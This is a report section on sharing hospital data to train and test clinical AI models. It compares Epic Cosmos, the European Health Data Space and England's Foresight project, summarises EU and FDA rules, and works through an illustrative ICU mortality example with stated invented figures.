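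Zenk and colleagues also tested models for this tumour across hospitals. They sent 41 models, all trained on a pooled collection of scans, to 32 institutions, 24 of which had contributed no training data. Most models did well at most institutions. The best models had similar scores at any given institution and tended to do worse at the same institutions. The top-ranked model failed on some patients even at hospitals whose scans it had trained on. The researchers suggest that current models may need adapting to each institution before hospitals can use them widely.

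## What the results imply for sharing health data

Hospitals can usually get outside records only through an arrangement that sets who contributes data, who may use it and for what. These rules also affect whether researchers can test a model on hospitals it wasn't trained on, because they need to know which records came from the same hospital, though not the hospital's name.

### Three arrangements for sharing records

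A health system that uses Epic's software can join Cosmos, Epic's shared database, by contributing its records, and in return it may use everyone else's. Under the *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), in the copy for a North Carolina health system, Epic asks members for data on all patient encounters, without names and other direct identifiers. Members may freely use the database for research they fund themselves, but they need Epic's approval for other research. Epic may also use the data to improve its software. According to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*, members elect a council of 15 to oversee the rules, nobody may sell the data, and patient-level records never leave Epic's portal.

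Joining Cosmos is hard to undo. Each contributor grants Epic and the other members a "perpetual and irrevocable license", and the records it has sent stay in use after it leaves. Hospitals that don't contribute can't use the data, and Waxler and colleagues write that applications built on Cosmos are also only for contributing health systems.

The agreement bars users from trying to identify the organisations behind the records. Researchers could still test models at unseen hospitals if the database gave each hospital an anonymous number, as eICU does, but the agreement doesn't mention such numbers. Epic itself can apparently trace records to their source, because Waxler and colleagues describe reporting quality problems to the organisations that supplied the data. Epic could therefore keep some health systems out of training, test the model on them and publish the results without naming them.

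The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will grant access by permit instead of membership. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to supply records when a public authority, called a health data access body, approves a request. Researchers, companies and public institutions can apply to use the data for research, including training and testing algorithms, and for policy and regulation, but not for marketing. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, they will work in secure environments from which they cannot download personal data, and patients can opt out.

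The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but researchers will have to wait for the data. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt several sets of detailed rules. Secondary use (for purposes other than the patient's own care) begins in March 2029 for most data, including electronic health records, and in March 2031 for the rest, such as genomic data. Countries outside the EU can apply to join from March 2035.

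The ban on re-identification protects patients, and the Commission's overview doesn't extend it to hospitals. The Commission promises a system that shows researchers what data exist and where, so researchers may be able to request records from particular hospitals and set some hospitals' records aside for testing, unless access bodies merge the records before releasing them.

NHS England holds national records centrally and lets approved researchers work on them inside its secure environment. Researchers at University College London and King's College London used this environment to train Foresight, which predicts the next event in a patient's record, much as Comet does. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The developers call the dataset "broad but shallow"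 and hope to add blood tests, scans and doctors' notes.

NHS England paused the Foresight project in June 2025. The training data included general practitioner (GP) records that NHS England had collected for covid-19 research. A joint committee of two doctors' organisations said nobody had told it that researchers were using those records to train an AI model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. One of the two, the Royal College of General Practitioners, said the committee also wanted NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator (RCGP (2025)). Foresight's stated purpose was to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, so the dispute was partly about whether a general model of future illness counts as covid-19 research.

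medConfidential, a campaign group that strongly opposes the project, has published the fullest public account of what followed. *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the regulator found NHS England legally responsible for the data, not Health Data Research UK, the institute that helped arrange access. It also quotes an August 2026 preprint in which the researchers say they had run a first evaluation but had not asked to export the results when their access stopped. The group's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that the team has not submitted the project for approval. Foresight has therefore produced no officially checked evidence on whether a whole country's records make a better model.

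The government has since required NHS England to share the same GP records with approved health studies, generally only for participants who have given explicit consent (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). UK Biobank, which supplied Delphi-2M's training data, was one of three studies applying for access in March 2026. Requiring consent respects patients' choices, but volunteers for such studies tend to be healthier than the general population, so the data will be less representative than Foresight's.

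| | Epic Cosmos | European Health Data Space | England's national records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Epic customers that choose to join | Hospitals and other data holders across the EU | NHS hospitals and GP practices |
| Who may use the data | Contributors and Epic | Permit holders, including companies | Approved researchers |
| For what | Research, patient care and Epic's software | Research, innovation, policy and regulation | Approved research, with extra limits on covid-era GP records |
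| Can users tell hospitals apart? | They may not try to identify them | Possibly, depending on how access bodies release records | Probably, since admission records normally carry a code for the hospital trust |
| Position in late 2026 | Running | In force, with secondary use from 2029 | Foresight paused, wider use of GP records with consent |

England also has a service, OpenSAFELY, that leaves GP records where they are. Approved users can analyse pseudonymised records in the GP software suppliers' systems, as Pulse describes. The service began during the pandemic, and a pilot extends it to other purposes. The pilot's legal basis expires on 31 March 2027 unless the government changes the date, according to NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions 2025* (2025).

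GPs still have considerable control over their patients' records. In May 2026, the British Medical Association urged them to stop sharing data outside their practices, because of a dispute over their contract rather than over research (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). Two months earlier, a health minister had told Parliament that the government wanted national and regional bodies to decide on secondary uses of patient data (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *General Practitioners*).

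### What rules and standards ask of the data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems, which include many AI medical devices. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting where the system will operate, to the extent that its purpose requires. Developers must assess how much data they need, but the article sets no minimum.

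These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help developers check results by ethnicity, which they can't do with the many datasets that don't record it.

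The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, show that the data represent the patients the device is for, and report results for relevant subgroups. The guidance will not be binding even when final. In early 2026, the final version was on the FDA's B-list of guidance it plans to finish as resources permit.

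The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus from 2024, are also voluntary. They call for creators of health datasets to document who is in the data, who is missing and any known biases, and for developers to identify groups that a model might serve badly and test it on them.

All three therefore call for representative data, but none sets a minimum amount or requires a separate test at every hospital that adopts a model. A model can satisfy all three and still fail at a particular hospital, so each hospital has to gather its own evidence.

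Another FDA document, the final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), may make it easier to act on that evidence. It concerns changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application for each, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. A plan that covered recalibration or further training on local data could let a manufacturer adapt its model to each hospital.

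### A hospital with 2,000 records

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which intensive care patients will die. It has 2,000 patient records covering five years, and 8% of those patients died, so it has 160 deaths to learn from. It can add a pooled dataset to its own records, join a federated network or use a ready-made model. The scores and patient numbers in this example are invented.

The hospital should first set aside its newest 500 records, with about 40 deaths, for a single test at the end. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.08. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, because an unusual group of patients tends to raise or lower both scores together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.05. The final test can detect a large gain or a serious failure, but not an improvement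 of 0.01.

For every comparison before that, the hospital can use the other 1,500 records. It splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on each part. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error on a difference is then about 0.03.

The second step is to train a simple local model as a baseline. In the study by Burkhart and colleagues, local training became competitive at around 3,000 patients, so this hospital probably has something to gain from outside data. It should run the ready-made model on the same 1,500 patients, first unchanged and then after further training on local records. This is the cheapest of the three offers, and no records have to leave the hospital. But the hospital needs to ask whether the developer trained the model on the hospital's own patients. If the hospital belongs to Cosmos, for example, a model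 trained on Cosmos may already have learned from some of the same records, and only later patients would give a fair test.

Next, the hospital can estimate how similar each possible partner is to itself. The similarity score needs only about 100 patients from each hospital, but it predicts the benefit weakly, so it is better for deciding which partner to try first than for ruling any out. If a pooled dataset has no hospital codes, the hospital can calculate only one score for the whole pool, which could hide a very good or very bad partner.

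The hospital should then compare death rates and label definitions. Suppose 16% of patients died at hospital A, twice the local rate, and a model trained there gives a patient a 20% risk. If the two hospitals differ only in how common death is, the correct local odds are

0.25 × (0.08/0.92) / (0.16/0.84) = 0.114

which is a risk of about 10%. Recalibration can correct this. With a gap that large, a pooled model might also learn to use the hospital as a shortcut, so the hospital should check its ranking within its own patients and not across the pool.

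Hospitals define death in intensive care in much the same way, but they define many other outcomes differently. For sepsis, the hospital could apply the partner's definition to a few hundred of its own records and count how many labels change. If many do, it should agree on one definition with the partner and relabel the data before training.

Now it can add sources one at a time, starting with the most similar. In the table, 32 of about 400 patients die each year, and each model flags the 40 patients it ranks highest.

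| Model | AUROC | Deaths among flagged patients, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Local records only | 0.76 | 11 |
| Ready-made, unchanged | 0.80 | 13 |
| Ready-made, trained further on local records | 0.82 | 14 |
| Local records and hospital A | 0.80 | 13 |
| Local records, A and B | 0.82 | 14 |
| Local records, A, B and C | 0.822 | 14 |

Outside data clearly helped, since the best models beat the local model by about 0.06, twice the margin of error. Adding Hospital C's data brought no detectable gain, and the 0.02 gain from Hospital B's data could also be chance. The adapted ready-made model did about as well as the pooled models without exchanging any records, so it is the better choice here. If it had scored 0.70, pooling the data would have been worth more effort.

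A federated network is harder to try in parts, because every site has to take part in each round of training. The hospital could ask for the network's current model and test it like any other ready-made model. Joining the network would probably not change that model much. If sites are weighted by number of patients and the network has 60,000 training patients, the hospital's 1,500 would make up 2.5% of each average. The hospital would probably still need to train the resulting model further on its own records.

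The hospital then runs the chosen model once on the 500 records it set aside. If the model predicts 55 deaths and 40 occurred, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and the hospital should recalibrate the model. It should also compare predicted and actual deaths within each group of patients. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have only about four deaths, which is too few to judge by, so the hospital would have to combine its counts with those of other hospitals running the same model.

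It is best to decide beforehand what gain would justify another source. In the example, the adapted model flags about one more dying patient a year than the ready-made one, and doctors may not be able to save that patient. That gain is probably worth a few days of further training on records the hospital already holds, but it may not be worth a year of legal work, translating codes and sending 2,000 patients' records elsewhere. Another reason to try the ready-made model first is that the hospital can stop using it at any time but cannot withdraw records it has contributed to Cosmos.

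### The case for sharing widely

Sharing is most clearly worthwhile for rare diseases. A hospital serving 500,000 people would see about 15 new glioblastoma patients a year and would need more than 130 years to collect 2,000. King's College London similarly argued that data on all of England would allow Foresight to make predictions for every demographic group and for rare conditions. Foresight has not yet been shown to do this, but no single hospital could attempt it. Cosmos also has a tool that connects doctors treating patients with similar rare characteristics, which requires no prediction model.

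Small hospitals gain too, but only if they can join the data-sharing arrangement. A hospital that doesn't use Epic's software cannot join Cosmos, even if its patients would benefit. A permit system like the European one is more open, although a small hospital may lack the staff to apply for data and work with it.

Testing models at outside hospitals may be the best reason to share data, because large hospitals need it as much as small ones and it requires moving much less data. Zenk and colleagues sent tumour models to 32 institutions, so the patients' scans could stay where they were. A hospital can return the model's AUROC, the numbers of predicted and actual deaths, and the same figures for each patient group. From 2029, the European Health Data Space could let developers run such tests in many countries, if the bodies that control access to the data let developers tell the hospitals apart.

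### The case for restraint

The Foresight dispute shows that sharing can break down over consent even when the security is good. The GP records stayed in NHS England's environment, and the companies supplying the computing power had no access to them, but the doctors objected to the purpose. Trust can also suffer for reasons unrelated to a particular model. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a minister told members of Parliament that distrust of the American company Palantir was driving opt-outs, which had risen by about 60,000 in four months.

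That is about 0.1% of the 57 million people in Foresight's data, so the loss of volume hardly matters. But if the people who opt out come mainly from certain groups or areas, the data become less representative, and adding other people's records won't correct that.

Removing names also doesn't make records anonymous. Suppose one person in 2,000 enters hospital on any given day, and someone knows two dates on which a neighbour did. If admissions were independent, about 14 other people in a dataset of 57 million would match both dates. Knowing the neighbour's sex and decade of birth would probably reduce that number to fewer than one. ZME Science quoted Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, as saying it is "very hard with rich health data to give 100 per cent certainty" that nobody could recognise a person.

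A trained model may carry some of the same risk, because it can memorise parts of its training data. This matters for federated networks and ready-made models, where the weights leave the hospital even though the records don't. NHS England keeps Foresight itself inside the secure environment for reasons like this. Researchers are also working on ways to check other models for memorisation, as in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026). The risk is probably highest for patients with unusual histories, who are also among those who could gain most from larger datasets.

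Outside records often improve large hospitals' own models very little, which gives these hospitals another reason to limit sharing. Yet smaller hospitals need their records. Cosmos partly addresses this by limiting access to organisations that contribute data, and Epic also shares some of the fees from privately funded research with contributors. Where no such exchange exists, a large hospital could still help smaller ones by testing their models on its own patients, or by releasing a trained model after checking it for memorised records.
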